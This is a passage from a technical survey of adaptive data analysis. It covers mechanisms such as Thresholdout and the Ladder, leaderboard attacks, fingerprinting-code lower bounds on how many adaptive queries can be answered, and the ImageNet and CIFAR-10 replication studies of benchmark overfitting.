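Russo and Zou's bound limits the average error rather than the chance of a large one. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) uses a corrected version of one of their results to check confidence intervals that an analyst has guessed by rule of thumb. Jung and colleagues report that the intervals this method certifies are often orders of magnitude narrower than the theoretical ones.

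A mechanism can also limit what its answers reveal about the sample without adding noise. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) considers queries that look at only w randomly drawn data points and return one of r possible values. Blanc proves that the mutual information between the sample and all the answers is at most 4/n times the sum of w(r − 1) over the queries. His proof rests on stability, like those from differential privacy, but he removes a random half of the sample instead of swapping one point. He then compares each answer with one simulated from the remaining half (see the notes *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling*).

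To estimate a classifier's accuracy in this way, the mechanism draws a random photograph, records whether the classifier is right, repeats this many times and reports the share of correct labels. Each draw has w = 1 and r = 2, so it reveals at most 4/n. An error of α takes about 1/α² draws per query, so k queries reveal at most 4k/(α²n). Russo and Zou's bound then gives an average bias of at most √(2k)/(αn), which is below α once n exceeds √(2k)/α², the same scaling as with Gaussian noise. Blanc's full theorem covers all k answers with high probability but adds logarithmic factors. It is also tighter for classifiers whose accuracy is close to 0 or 1.

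Subsampling does not meet the definition of differential privacy with useful parameters. On each draw, a query that returns 1 only for one particular photograph reveals that photograph's presence with probability 1/n, so δ is at least 1/n. Blanc's result therefore shows that an analysis can be safe against adaptivity without protecting every data point. It also applies to procedures that already work on random subsets, such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

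### Few rounds, known populations and correlated data

The sample size of order √k/α² allows for an analyst who adapts after every answer. If the queries come in only r rounds, each round can use a separate part of the data, and n need only be of order r·log k/α². The majority-vote attack has two rounds, so two sets of about 565 photographs each would keep 1,000 answers within ten points, while the general guarantee requires 270,000 photographs.

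To exploit this, someone has to know r. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* presents AdaptFun, a tool that computes an upper limit on the number of rounds from an analysis's source code. It builds a graph of which query results can influence which later queries, estimates how often each part of the code can run, and searches for the longest chain of dependent queries. In the paper's experiments, splitting the data gave the lowest error for an analysis with two rounds, and adding Gaussian noise lowered the error for one with 400 rounds. The analyst's decision rule must be written as a program in a simple language, so the method doesn't work for a researcher who decides by judgement.

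Partial knowledge of the population can also reduce computation. Mechanisms that maintain a model of the whole population can answer k adaptive queries with a sample that grows only as log k, but their running time generally grows with the number of possible data points, which is enormous for photographs. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) avoids this growth in running time when the mechanism can sample from a known distribution that gives every data point at least λ times its true population probability. This holds with λ = 1/2 if the inputs come from a known process, such as a simulation, and only their two-valued labels are unknown.

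Huh's mechanism keeps a rough model of the sample and answers from it, correcting the model only when its answer is too far from the sample average. The number of corrections is at most of order 1/(λα²), regardless of the number of queries. A short record of the corrections determines every query the analyst asks, so the proof can use a union bound over all possible records instead of differential privacy. The required sample is of order log(k/α)/(λα⁴), apart from a term for the failure probability. Because of the α⁴ factor, the mechanism needs a smaller sample than Gaussian noise only when k is very large.

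All the sample sizes above assume that the data points are independent. The last step of the swapping argument depends on this, because if the sample contains near copies of photograph i, replacing that one photograph does not remove its influence on the choice of query. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, allow correlated data but restrict the analyst to queries whose sample average would be close to the population average on a fresh sample, so exact averages would suffice for queries fixed in advance. For a fixed accuracy, adding noise to sample averages lets a mechanism answer about n² adaptive queries on independent data, but only about n on correlated data. Their attack, which succeeds however much noise the mechanism adds, uses samples made up of a few distinct items, each repeated many times, and identifies the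 items one after another from the noisy answers.

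## Thresholdout and the Ladder, two mechanisms that reveal little

Every query answered by the Gaussian mechanism adds to the privacy loss, even if the analyst could have predicted the answer. Thresholdout, by contrast, releases a holdout average only when it differs from the training average by more than a threshold, and the Ladder releases a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Their replies to all other queries reveal almost nothing about the holdout set.

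### Counting transcripts in bits

Much of the benefit of revealing little comes from counting possible transcripts, as in the union bound for the majority vote, and needs no noise. Dwork and colleagues turn the count into a general theorem about description length. Suppose a procedure A takes the sample S and outputs one of at most 2ᵇ possible transcripts. For each transcript y, let R(y) be the set of samples on which the analysis chosen after y would go wrong, for instance because its classifier scores five points above its population accuracy. If P(S ∈ R(y)) ≤ β for every fixed y, then

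P(S ∈ R(A(S))) ≤ 2ᵇ·β

The proof is a union bound over the 2ᵇ transcripts. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data arose, and "going wrong" can mean any kind of failure. The independence of the data points matters only for calculating β, usually with Hoeffding's inequality. The margin for a classifier chosen after b bits is then the earlier margin for the majority vote, with b in place of k.

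Suppose a mechanism answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the 10,000 photographs, and the analyst uses all the answers to build one more classifier. If every pattern of answers is possible, b is 1,000 and the margin, with 95% confidence, is again 18.7 points. If the mechanism stops after ten "yes" answers, only about 2.7 × 10²³ patterns are possible, so recording one takes 78 bits and the margin falls to 5.4 points. If it stops after 50, the margin is 10.0 points. A long run of "no" answers adds few bits because the positions of the few "yes" answers determine the whole transcript.

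SparseValidate, also by Dwork and colleagues, applies this count directly. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the whole holdout set, phrased so that "yes" means a result has failed validation. The mechanism returns the true answer each time and stops after k questions or B failures, whichever comes first. If a question fixed in advance would raise a false alarm with probability at most β, an adaptively chosen question of the same kind does so with probability at most kᴮ·β.

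An analyst can also ask questions that aren't about averages, such as whether fitting a mixture of bell curves to the holdout set gives very different parameters from fitting it to the training set. Changing one data point may change the answer abruptly, in which case differential privacy would give no guarantee without added noise. The drawback is that an analyst who gets a "yes" learns that the result is wrong but not what the right value is. Dwork and colleagues suggest allowing more than two answers, which uses more bits per failure, or keeping a separate data set for corrected estimates.

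### Thresholdout line by line

Thresholdout returns a number for every query until its budget runs out. It takes five inputs: a training set, a holdout set, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The analyst can use the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the mechanism, which works as follows:

1. Draw Laplace noise of scale 2σ and add it to T. The result is the noisy threshold.
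2. Receive a query. If the budget is used up, refuse to answer.
3. Compute the query's average on the training set and its average on the holdout set. Draw new Laplace noise of scale 4σ, and check whether the difference between the averages, ignoring its sign, exceeds the noisy threshold plus this noise.
4. If it does not, return the training average, with no noise added.
5. If it does, return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold.

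Take a threshold of four points and a classifier that scores 88.5% on the training set and 87% on the holdout set. Thresholdout will normally answer 88.5%, which the analyst could have computed without it. The only news is that the holdout score is not far away. If another classifier scores 96% on the training set and 87% on the holdout set, the answer is 87% plus a little noise, and the budget shrinks by one. (The introduction to the paper by Dwork and colleagues describes this second answer as the noisy training average, but their algorithm and proof use the holdout average.)

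### Why agreement costs almost nothing

The privacy analysis uses the sparse vector technique, a standard differential privacy tool for finding the few queries that exceed a threshold. Suppose the differences for 500 queries in a row fall below the noisy threshold and the next one exceeds it. Replacing one holdout photograph changes each of the 501 differences by at most 1/n, so the first 500 would still fall below a noisy threshold that was 1/n higher. Raising the threshold noise by 1/n changes its probability density by a factor of at most exp(1/(2σn)), and this single factor accounts for all 500 queries together.

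For the last query to still exceed the raised threshold, its noise must be 2/n lower, which contributes another factor of exp(1/(2σn)). Releasing the holdout average contributes a factor of exp(1/(σn)). The whole run therefore has a privacy parameter of 2/(σn), whether there were 5 agreements or 50,000.

Over B disagreements, simple addition gives a total ε of 2B/(σn). The sharper composition bound grows only as √B. From these two bounds, Dwork and colleagues derive a guarantee for k adaptive queries. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within α of its population value until B queries have had training averages more than α/2 from the truth. This requires n to be at least of order

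( ln(k/β)/α² ) · min( B, √(B·ln(ln(k/β)/α)) )

The first factor is the sample size needed for k queries fixed in advance. The required n depends on k only through logarithms, so for a fixed budget B of detected overfits, k can be exponential in n. It grows with the budget as √B, so for a fixed k and α, B can grow roughly as n². Both extremes can't be reached at once, because n has to exceed roughly ln k·√B/α². Hardt says that the holdout can be used about n² times, which corresponds to the budget for detected overfits, while queries that detect no overfitting can be far more numerous.

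The theorem's constants are very large. For 1,000 queries with at most ten overfits, an accuracy of ten points and 95% confidence, its explicit conditions require about 17 million photographs. Adding Gaussian noise to all 1,000 answers requires about 270,000 under the later analysis by Jung and colleagues. Much of this difference comes from the older proof, and Dwork and colleagues say its parameter values are not intended for direct use.

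### An experiment with labels that mean nothing

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 synthetic examples, split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Each example had 10,000 independent, normally distributed attributes and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a fair coin. A simulated analyst computed each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets. It kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation. From these it selected the k attributes with the largest training correlations. The final classifier added them up, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation, and predicted the sign of the total.

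With an ordinary holdout set and k = 500, the classifier's accuracy averaged over 63% on both the training and holdout sets across 100 runs. No classifier can do better than 50% on these labels, and a test on 10,000 fresh examples showed that both scores were too high.

The size of the error follows from the same arithmetic as the majority vote. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the selection by luck, and their holdout correlations average about 0.015. Adding them up gives a lead of √500 × 0.015, or about 0.34 standard deviations, and Φ(0.34) is 63%.

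The analyst then repeated the procedure using Thresholdout, with T = 0.04 and a noise level of 0.01. The reported accuracy was now correct to within about 0.04, and the classifier barely overfitted to the holdout set. A noise attribute's training and holdout correlations seldom differ by as much as 0.04, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training correlation. The analyst therefore selected attributes almost entirely from the training set, and the holdout set could still score the final classifier almost as well as fresh data.

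In a second version, 20 attributes carried a weak signal: their averages were shifted by 0.06 in the direction of the label. A classifier using only these 20 could label about 61% of examples correctly. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not hide the real pattern. Both versions tested only one simple analyst strategy, and they used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise and a smaller threshold and noise level than the proof requires. They therefore show that the method can work at an ordinary sample size, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker at these settings.

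### When Thresholdout runs out

Once Thresholdout has used up its budget, the team needs a new holdout set. How soon depends on how well the training averages predict the holdout averages. A large neural network may label its training photographs almost perfectly but score 87% on new ones. That gap of nearly 13 points exceeds a four-point threshold, so a budget of ten lasts for only ten such networks.

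Dwork and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds if the first guesses come from somewhere other than the training set, such as a second data set that the team did not use to fit the networks. They also describe a one-sided version of Thresholdout that spends budget only when the training score is too favourable.

The threshold is hard to choose because it has to be larger than ordinary sampling differences. If a classifier is independent of both sets and each set has 10,000 photographs, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. A one-point threshold would then raise a false alarm for about 4% of such classifiers, even without the added noise. With only 100 photographs in each set, keeping the same rate would require a ten-point threshold. A higher threshold uses less of the budget, but Thresholdout then leaves larger errors uncorrected.

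### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard has a narrower task, since it only has to show how good the best submission is. The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, takes advantage of this. It displays a single score and has one parameter, the step size η. When a submission arrives, the Ladder computes its exact accuracy on the holdout set. If that accuracy exceeds the displayed score by more than η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays the result. Otherwise the displayed score does not change.

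If the step is one point and the displayed score is 87%, a submission that scores 87.6% doesn't change the displayed score, but one that scores 88.6% raises it to 89%.

Blum and Hardt judge the result by the leaderboard error. After each submission, they compare the displayed score with the best population accuracy among all submissions so far, and the leaderboard error is the largest gap that ever occurs. They prove that for a suitable step size it is, with high probability, at most of order

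( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The proof uses description length. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, and every change to the display raises it by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η changes, however many submissions arrive. To reconstruct the transcript, it is enough to know which submissions changed the display and what the new scores were. Each change takes about log₂ k bits for its position and log₂(1/η) bits for its value. The transcript therefore has a length of about

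(1/η)·log₂(k/η)

bits, and k appears only inside the logarithm. If the display revealed every score, the length would grow in proportion to k. By the description-length theorem, the sampling error is of order √(log k/(ηn)) when minor logarithmic terms are left out, and the step itself adds an error of up to η. A larger step reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal when η³ is about log k/n, which gives the cube root.

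For 10,000 photographs and 1,000 submissions, the count in the proof guarantees a leaderboard error below about 16 points, with 95% confidence. This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions k, reaching only 19 points for a million, but margins this wide are not much use. Because the bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of photographs n, halving it takes about eight times as many photographs, compared with four times for classifiers fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can improve on an error of order √(log k/n), even for fixed classifiers, which leaves a gap between this limit and what the Ladder achieves.

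### What the analyst gives up

The Ladder gives no estimate for a submission that fails to beat the best displayed score by the required step. If that score is 87%, submissions that score 60% and 87.6% get the same reply. The team cannot tell whether a change helped slightly or did serious harm, and it cannot compare two ideas that both fall short of the step. If five separate improvements are each worth 0.3 points, the team sees no gain until it combines enough of them in one submission to clear the step. This makes the Ladder a poor guide for a search that needs a graded score for every attempt. Researchers have since used a one-bit version with AI agents, and the Frontier Ladder extends the idea to several criteria.

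The Ladder may do little harm in a real competition. Blum and Hardt used a variant that sets its own step size to replay 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, where 3,600 examples counted towards the public leaderboard. The rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, with only a few neighbouring entries in the top ten changing places. However, the contest had shown little overfitting under Kaggle's own leaderboard, so the replay does not show that the Ladder prevented any.

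The Ladder's performance against the majority-vote attack is evidence that it protects the holdout. If an attacker submits 1,000 random classifiers in turn, only about seven or eight on average will beat the best score so far, even when no margin is required. The attacker therefore gets a handful of useful answers instead of the 1,000 that exact scores would provide. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 labels, the displayed score of the final vote was no further from its true value than the score of the luckiest random submission would typically be.

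### Choosing the step and counting the accounts

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) suggests a rule of thumb of about 1,000 examples for a step of 0.1 and a million for a step of 0.01. The rule leaves out the constants and logarithms in the cube-root bound. With 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Zheng's theorem requires about 25,000 examples for a step of 0.1 and 22 million for a step of 0.01. Few competitions have enough examples to guarantee a leaderboard accurate to 0.01 on this basis.

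The self-adjusting variant doesn't require choosing a step, but an attacker can exploit it. It releases a score whenever the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best so far. This standard error shrinks as the two submissions become more alike. Zheng's attacker starts with a list that gives one label to half the photographs and the other label to the rest, then swaps the labels of two photographs at a time. When a swap makes both labels correct, accuracy rises by 2/n, which exceeds the standard error of about √2/n, so the variant releases the new score. The attacker keeps the swap and tries another pair. With a fixed step, a gain that small would not change the displayed score.

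Opening several accounts also weakens the Ladder. If organisers run a separate Ladder for each account, a participant can combine what they all reveal, and Zheng's bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. If the participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder becomes an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt propose a more cautious design in which everyone shares one Ladder for each rank, so it does not depend on how many accounts anybody holds.

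*Climbing a shaky ladder* describes an attack that works with a single account. The majority-vote attack normally stalls because random classifiers soon stop beating the best score so far. But an attacker who already knows the labels of some easy photographs can mislabel them at first and correct a few more with each submission. The overall score then keeps rising, so the Ladder keeps releasing information about the random guesses on the other photographs.

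The paper's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds Laplace noise to both the comparison and the released score. Like Thresholdout, it uses up its privacy budget mainly when it releases a new score. Its error is of order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. The paper also proves that a leaderboard whose released scores stay very close to the exact sample scores cannot do better than about n^(−1/3). For 10,000 photographs, these rates give errors of 2.5 and 4.6 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority vote, but for 10,000 photographs that standard deviation is three percentage points in a displayed score.

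### Small holdout sets

Medical competitions often have only a few hundred patients. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) show that the Ladder can fail badly on data this small. They adapted it to regression, scored by mean squared error, and required each improvement to pass a significance test. They simulated 120 patients with 1,000 features and shuffled the outcomes, so that no feature had any real connection to them. The leaderboard used data from about 40 patients.

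Their attacker submits 1,000 models one at a time, each with a single feature, and keeps the feature that caused the last change in the displayed score. The attacker then submits 999 models that each pair it with one other feature, and again keeps the feature behind the last change. After ten such rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model has an error of about 0.4 on the leaderboard. Its expected error on the final test set is close to 1, no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone. The attacker has used each change in the display to identify a feature that happened to fit the 40 patients.

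The result is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, which covers only losses between 0 and 1 and would guarantee nothing useful for 40 patients anyway. Organisers can block the attack by limiting submissions. On data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, again with shuffled outcomes, overfitting grew with each round of the attack, though a stricter significance test reduced it.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also propose a version of the Ladder called LadderBoot. It adds noise to each released score by computing the score from random resamples of the leaderboard data. Averaging over more resamples gives honest participants a more precise score but makes it easier for an attacker to find features that fit by chance. LadderBoot performed better than the Ladder in their experiments, but it has no proven error bound better than the Ladder's.

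## How many adaptive questions any mechanism can answer

A mechanism that adds Gaussian noise can answer about n² adaptive queries from n examples at a fixed accuracy, because the number of examples it needs grows as the square root of the number of queries. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n³. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, then lowered this limit to order n², which matches the noise mechanism up to logarithmic factors.

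The limit applies even to mechanisms that are barely accurate. A mechanism that always answers one half has an error of at most 0.5. Steinke and Ullman prove that no efficient mechanism can guarantee an error of at most 0.495 on 60% of a sequence of order n² queries, even if the guarantee may fail half the time.

### Recovering the sample from accurate answers

The attack comes from work on watermarking. Suppose a company sells a film to many customers and marks each copy differently. A group of pirates might splice their copies together to obscure the marks. A fingerprinting code is a way of choosing the marks so that the company can trace the spliced copy to at least one pirate. It assumes that wherever all the pirates' copies carry the same mark, the spliced copy carries it too.

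In the attack on a mechanism, the population consists of N = 2,000n equally likely items. The n sampled items correspond to the pirates, and the mechanism's answers correspond to the spliced copy. The analyst wants to find out which items are in the sample, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a number p between 0 and 1 at random, favouring values near the ends.
2. Build a query that gives each item the value 1 with probability p and the value 0 otherwise.
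3. Submit the query, and round the answer to a = +1 if it is above one half and to a = −1 if not.
4. Add a·(c − p)/√(p(1 − p)) to each item's score, where c is the value that the item received.

Suppose for now that items outside the sample do not affect the answer. The score of such an item is then a random walk whose steps have mean 0 and variance 1, so after k queries it is typically about √k from zero.

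The scores of sampled items drift upwards. Let g(p) be the expected rounded answer for a given p. At p = 0 every item has the value 0, so an accurate mechanism's rounded answer is −1, and at p = 1 it is +1. As p increases, g must therefore rise from −1 to +1, and the mechanism can detect the change only through the values of its sampled items. Differentiating g makes this precise:

g′(p) = E[ a·Σ(cᵢ − p) ] / (p(1 − p))

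where the sum runs over the sampled items. The sample's total score therefore gains √(p(1 − p))·g′(p) on average from a query with that p. Steinke and Ullman draw p with a density close to 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which cancels the square root. Averaged over p, the gain per query is

(1/π)·∫ g′(p) dp = (g(1) − g(0))/π = 2/π

or about 0.64. This holds however much noise the mechanism adds, provided that it is accurate at the two ends.

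After k queries, the gain averages 0.64k/n per item. It exceeds the random drift of √k once k passes about 2.5n², or 250 million queries for 10,000 photographs. With the constants in Steinke and Ullman's proof, the attack takes about four million times n² queries. The result therefore shows how the limit grows with n, but a team cannot use it to predict when a particular holdout set will fail.

A mechanism could base all its answers on a single sampled item, so a rising total does not mean that every sampled item has a high score. The analyst therefore removes items one at a time. Once an item's score passes a threshold, the analyst gives it the value 0 in every later query, so the mechanism gets no more information from it. Hardt and Ullman start a new fingerprinting code after each recovered item, which takes about n² queries per item and n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman keep the remaining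 items' scores instead of restarting, and their attack needs only order n² queries for the whole sample.

Once the analyst has recovered every sampled item, it sets those items to 0 in all further queries. The mechanism then receives the same information whether the population average is near 0 or near 1, so its answer can only be a guess. Setting the recovered items to 0 hardly changes that average, because the sample contains at most one in every 2,000 of the population's items.

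The attack also violates privacy. Exact averages stay accurate for the sample no matter how many queries arrive, but Steinke and Ullman show that any efficient mechanism that is accurate for its sample on order n² adaptive queries reveals essentially the whole sample. Below about n² queries, a mechanism can be both differentially private and accurate.

### How encryption confines the mechanism to its sample

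Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism natural if its answer depends only on the query's values on the sampled items. Mechanisms that return the exact average are natural, and so are those that add noise to it. The attack defeats every natural mechanism, no matter how much computing power it has.

Other mechanisms could use the query's description. If an analyst submits a classifier as a program, for example, the mechanism can run it on photographs from other sources. In the attack, the query lists a value for each of the N items, so a mechanism could average the whole list and answer perfectly.

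The analyst prevents this by encrypting the list. Each item in the population has its own secret key, and a data point consists of the item's number and key. The analyst encrypts each item's value with that item's key and submits all N encrypted values. To evaluate the query on a data point, the mechanism uses the point's key to decrypt the matching value. It can decrypt the values of its n sampled items this way, but an efficient mechanism can extract no information from the other encrypted values, so it has to behave like a natural mechanism.

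The encryption is secure if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but almost all of cryptography assumes they do.

### Computing power and the size of the domain

The n² limit for general mechanisms therefore depends on two conditions. First, the mechanism must be efficient, meaning that its running time is polynomial in n, the length of a data point and the size of the query. Second, the domain, or set of possible data points, must be large enough to contain the keys. If each data point is d bits long, the domain has 2ᵈ points, and this number must grow faster than any fixed power of n. When the domain is much smaller than the sample, sample averages are accurate for every possible query, so adaptivity does no harm.

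If the domain is large enough, the limit holds even for mechanisms with unlimited computing power. The analyst can then use a one-time pad, which is encryption that no amount of computing can break but that needs a key as long as all the messages together. Steinke and Ullman's attack defeats every mechanism when data points have on the order of n² bits. Hardt and Ullman's version needs about n³ bits. They give genetic studies as an example of data with few samples and many dimensions, since a study may cover hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

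On smaller domains, slow mechanisms can answer exponentially many queries. One of them is private multiplicative weights. Like Huh's mechanism, it answers from a model that it corrects only when necessary, but its model stores a separate probability for every possible data point. Up to constants and logarithms, such a mechanism can answer exp(n/√d) queries. According to *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Lyu and Talwar showed in 2025 that this is the best possible.

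For a survey of 10,000 people with 100 yes-or-no answers each, n/√d is 1,000, and exp(1,000) is far more than n² = 10⁸. But the mechanism would have to track 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities, or about 10³⁰. For 10,000 small colour photographs of 1.2 million bits each, n/√d is about 9, and exp(9) is far below n², so this method would not help even with unlimited computing time.

### What the attacker has to know

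In these proofs the analyst chooses the population and therefore knows every secret key. This is unrealistic, because someone who already knows the population has no reason to ask about it. But the analyst needs this advantage only for the encryption. Against a natural mechanism, the population can be the numbers from 1 to N, with nothing secret about it.

Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia removed the analyst's advantage in 2023 with a "balanced" model, in which one party chooses the population and a separate analyst, who does not share that party's secrets, chooses the queries. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* reports their finding that answering more than about n² queries is still hard in this model. The analyst doesn't have the secret keys, but public-key encryption lets it encrypt messages that only the holder of the matching key can read.

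The barrier therefore holds even if the analyst has no inside knowledge of the population, but it requires an analyst who designs queries to defeat the mechanism. Hardt and Ullman suggest that the difficulty of preventing false discoveries in collaborative research may be inherent, but their theorem supports this only for mechanisms that must withstand every possible analyst. Ordinary researchers do not encrypt their queries, and the theorem does not establish how many questions they could safely ask.

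### Mechanisms without randomness

The general-purpose mechanisms that reach n² queries add random noise or draw random subsamples. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* proves that some randomness is necessary against analysts with unlimited computing power, who can force any deterministic mechanism into an error of more than 0.1 within order n·log n queries.

The proof elaborates on the method of guessing a number by repeatedly halving the possibilities. For a natural deterministic mechanism and a population of N = 20n equally likely items, the analyst lists every possible sample and works out how the mechanism would answer on each. After each real answer, the analyst crosses out the samples that would have produced a different one. The analyst therefore needs queries for which any accurate answer eliminates a fixed share of the list.

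To find one, the analyst orders the items and considers the queries q₀ to q_N, where qⱼ gives the value 1 to the first j items and 0 to the rest. The population average is 0 for q₀ and 1 for q_N, so for nearly all the listed samples, the mechanism's answer must start near 0 and end near 1. Consecutive queries differ on only one item, and a natural mechanism's answer can change only if its sample contains that item. At the start, each item appears in at most 5% of the listed samples, so the share of samples with an answer above one half changes by at most five percentage points between consecutive queries and must be close to 50% at some query. Whatever the mechanism answers to that query, a large part of the list drops out. In later rounds, some items may appear in most of the remaining samples, and the analyst gives these items the value 1 in every query.

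When only one sample remains, the analyst can ask one query that is 1 on exactly the items in that sample and another that is 1 everywhere. The mechanism cannot distinguish the two queries, so it gives the same answer to both, but their population averages are at most 5% and exactly 100%, respectively.

Each query provably removes at least a tenth of the list. For 10,000 examples, the attack takes about 1.2 million queries, while n² would be 100 million. No real analyst could carry out the attack, because the number of samples on the initial list has 53,011 digits.

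Random noise protects a mechanism because a noisy answer is compatible with many different samples, but a small amount of randomness isn't enough. If the mechanism uses b random bits, the analyst can list every combination of sample and random bits, and the attack succeeds within order n·log n + b queries. A mechanism that answers about n² queries therefore needs about n² random bits.

To extend this attack to mechanisms that read the whole query, the paper hides each item in one of an enormous number of positions and fills the others with random bits. The mechanism's answer can then depend only very weakly on most positions, very probably including the one that holds the item. Encryption does not work here, because a deterministic mechanism could use the encrypted values as a source of noise. The construction needs data points of order n²·log n bits. A preliminary version from July 2026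 proved the result only under more restrictive conditions. The paper credits ChatGPT (Astra 6) with the general proof, which its authors edited and verified.

A deterministic mechanism can still answer about n² queries from an analyst with limited computing power. It gets its first random bits from the order of the sample. The mechanism divides half of the sample into blocks and checks whether the first part of each block comes before the second part in alphabetical order. Both outcomes are equally likely, so each block yields a fair random bit. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one that looks random to any efficient test, turns these bits into noise for queries on the other half. If an efficient analyst could defeat this mechanism but not one with truly random noise, the attack would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two kinds of noise,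 which the generator's definition rules out.

### The cost of higher accuracy

The n² limit treats the accuracy α as fixed. For smaller α, the noise mechanism needs about √k/α² examples, but the best known lower bound was only √k/α + 1/α². The 1/α² term is the number of examples needed for a single query, up to a constant. The √k/α term comes from diluting the hard population with blanks, which are data points on which every query is 0, until only a fraction of about 2α of the points are hard. An error of α on the whole population then corresponds to an error of about one half on the hard part. Only about 2αn of the n examples come from the hard part, and at least order √k of these are needed, so n must be at least of order √k/α.

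For about a decade, nobody knew which of the two bounds was right. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, present a mechanism that needs only √k/α + 1/α² examples, up to powers of logarithms, whatever the domain. They report verifying their results in Lean, software that checks each step of a proof.

For 10,000 queries at an accuracy of one percentage point, the old formula gives a million examples and the new one 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The omitted factors may be large, so these figures are useful for comparing how the requirements scale but not for deciding how much data to collect. For fixed α, the number of answerable queries still grows as n².

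Earlier mechanisms needed more data because they kept their answers close to the sample averages. For those averages to be within α of the population values, the transcript's privacy parameter ε also had to be about α. Gribelyuk and colleagues allow a larger ε and correct for the resulting bias. They prove that a single set of nearly equal weights on the sampled points makes the weighted averages accurate for every query the analyst asked. The mechanism cannot know these weights in advance because they depend on the finished transcript. It starts with equal weights and shifts them whenever a check against other data shows that an answer is too far off. Each shift brings the weights closer to the ideal ones by at least a minimum amount, so only about ε²/α² shifts are necessary.

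The data used for checking also need protection from overfitting. A single separate holdout set would need about 1/α³ examples. Gribelyuk and colleagues instead divide the sample into a chain of blocks. They use each block to check the one below it, and adjust its weights when it disagrees with the block above. From one block to the next, the privacy parameter halves and the limit on corrections falls to a quarter of its previous value. The last block needs so few corrections that it can keep equal weights throughout.

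A gap remains when the domain is finite and known in advance. Combining the new mechanism with private multiplicative weights gives a sample size of about

1/α² + min( √k/α, √d/α² )

for data points of d bits, while the lower bound that Gribelyuk and colleagues quote is about min(√k, √d)/α + 1/α². The two can still differ by a factor of up to 1/α.

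## Why reused benchmarks have mostly held up, and what several criteria change

Public benchmarks usually report exact scores, so the worst-case theory guarantees very little once researchers have tuned models against those scores for years. In 2019, two teams with some members in common measured how much overfitting had occurred in practice. One collected new test photographs for two heavily used image benchmarks, and the other compared the public and hidden scores of past Kaggle competitions. Both found much less overfitting than the theory allows.

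### New photographs for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students followed the original instructions to select 2,000 photographs from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, the team took 10,000 photographs uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr around the same time as the originals. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each photograph showed the intended object. The team then used the old and new sets to test models from a decade of research.

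Every model scored lower on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
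| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The absolute drops in accuracy were large. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones.

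Recht and colleagues split the fall in a model's score into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score)

Here A is the model's population accuracy for the distribution behind the old photographs, and A′ is its population accuracy for the distribution behind the new ones. The first bracket measures overfitting through reuse. The middle bracket is positive if the new photographs are harder. The last bracket is ordinary sampling error, since nobody had tuned a model to the new photographs. With 10,000 photographs, that error is at most about one point.

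We can't tell from one model's fall how much each part contributed, but comparing many models helps. Later models lost less accuracy on new photographs than earlier ones. If reuse had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to harder photographs.

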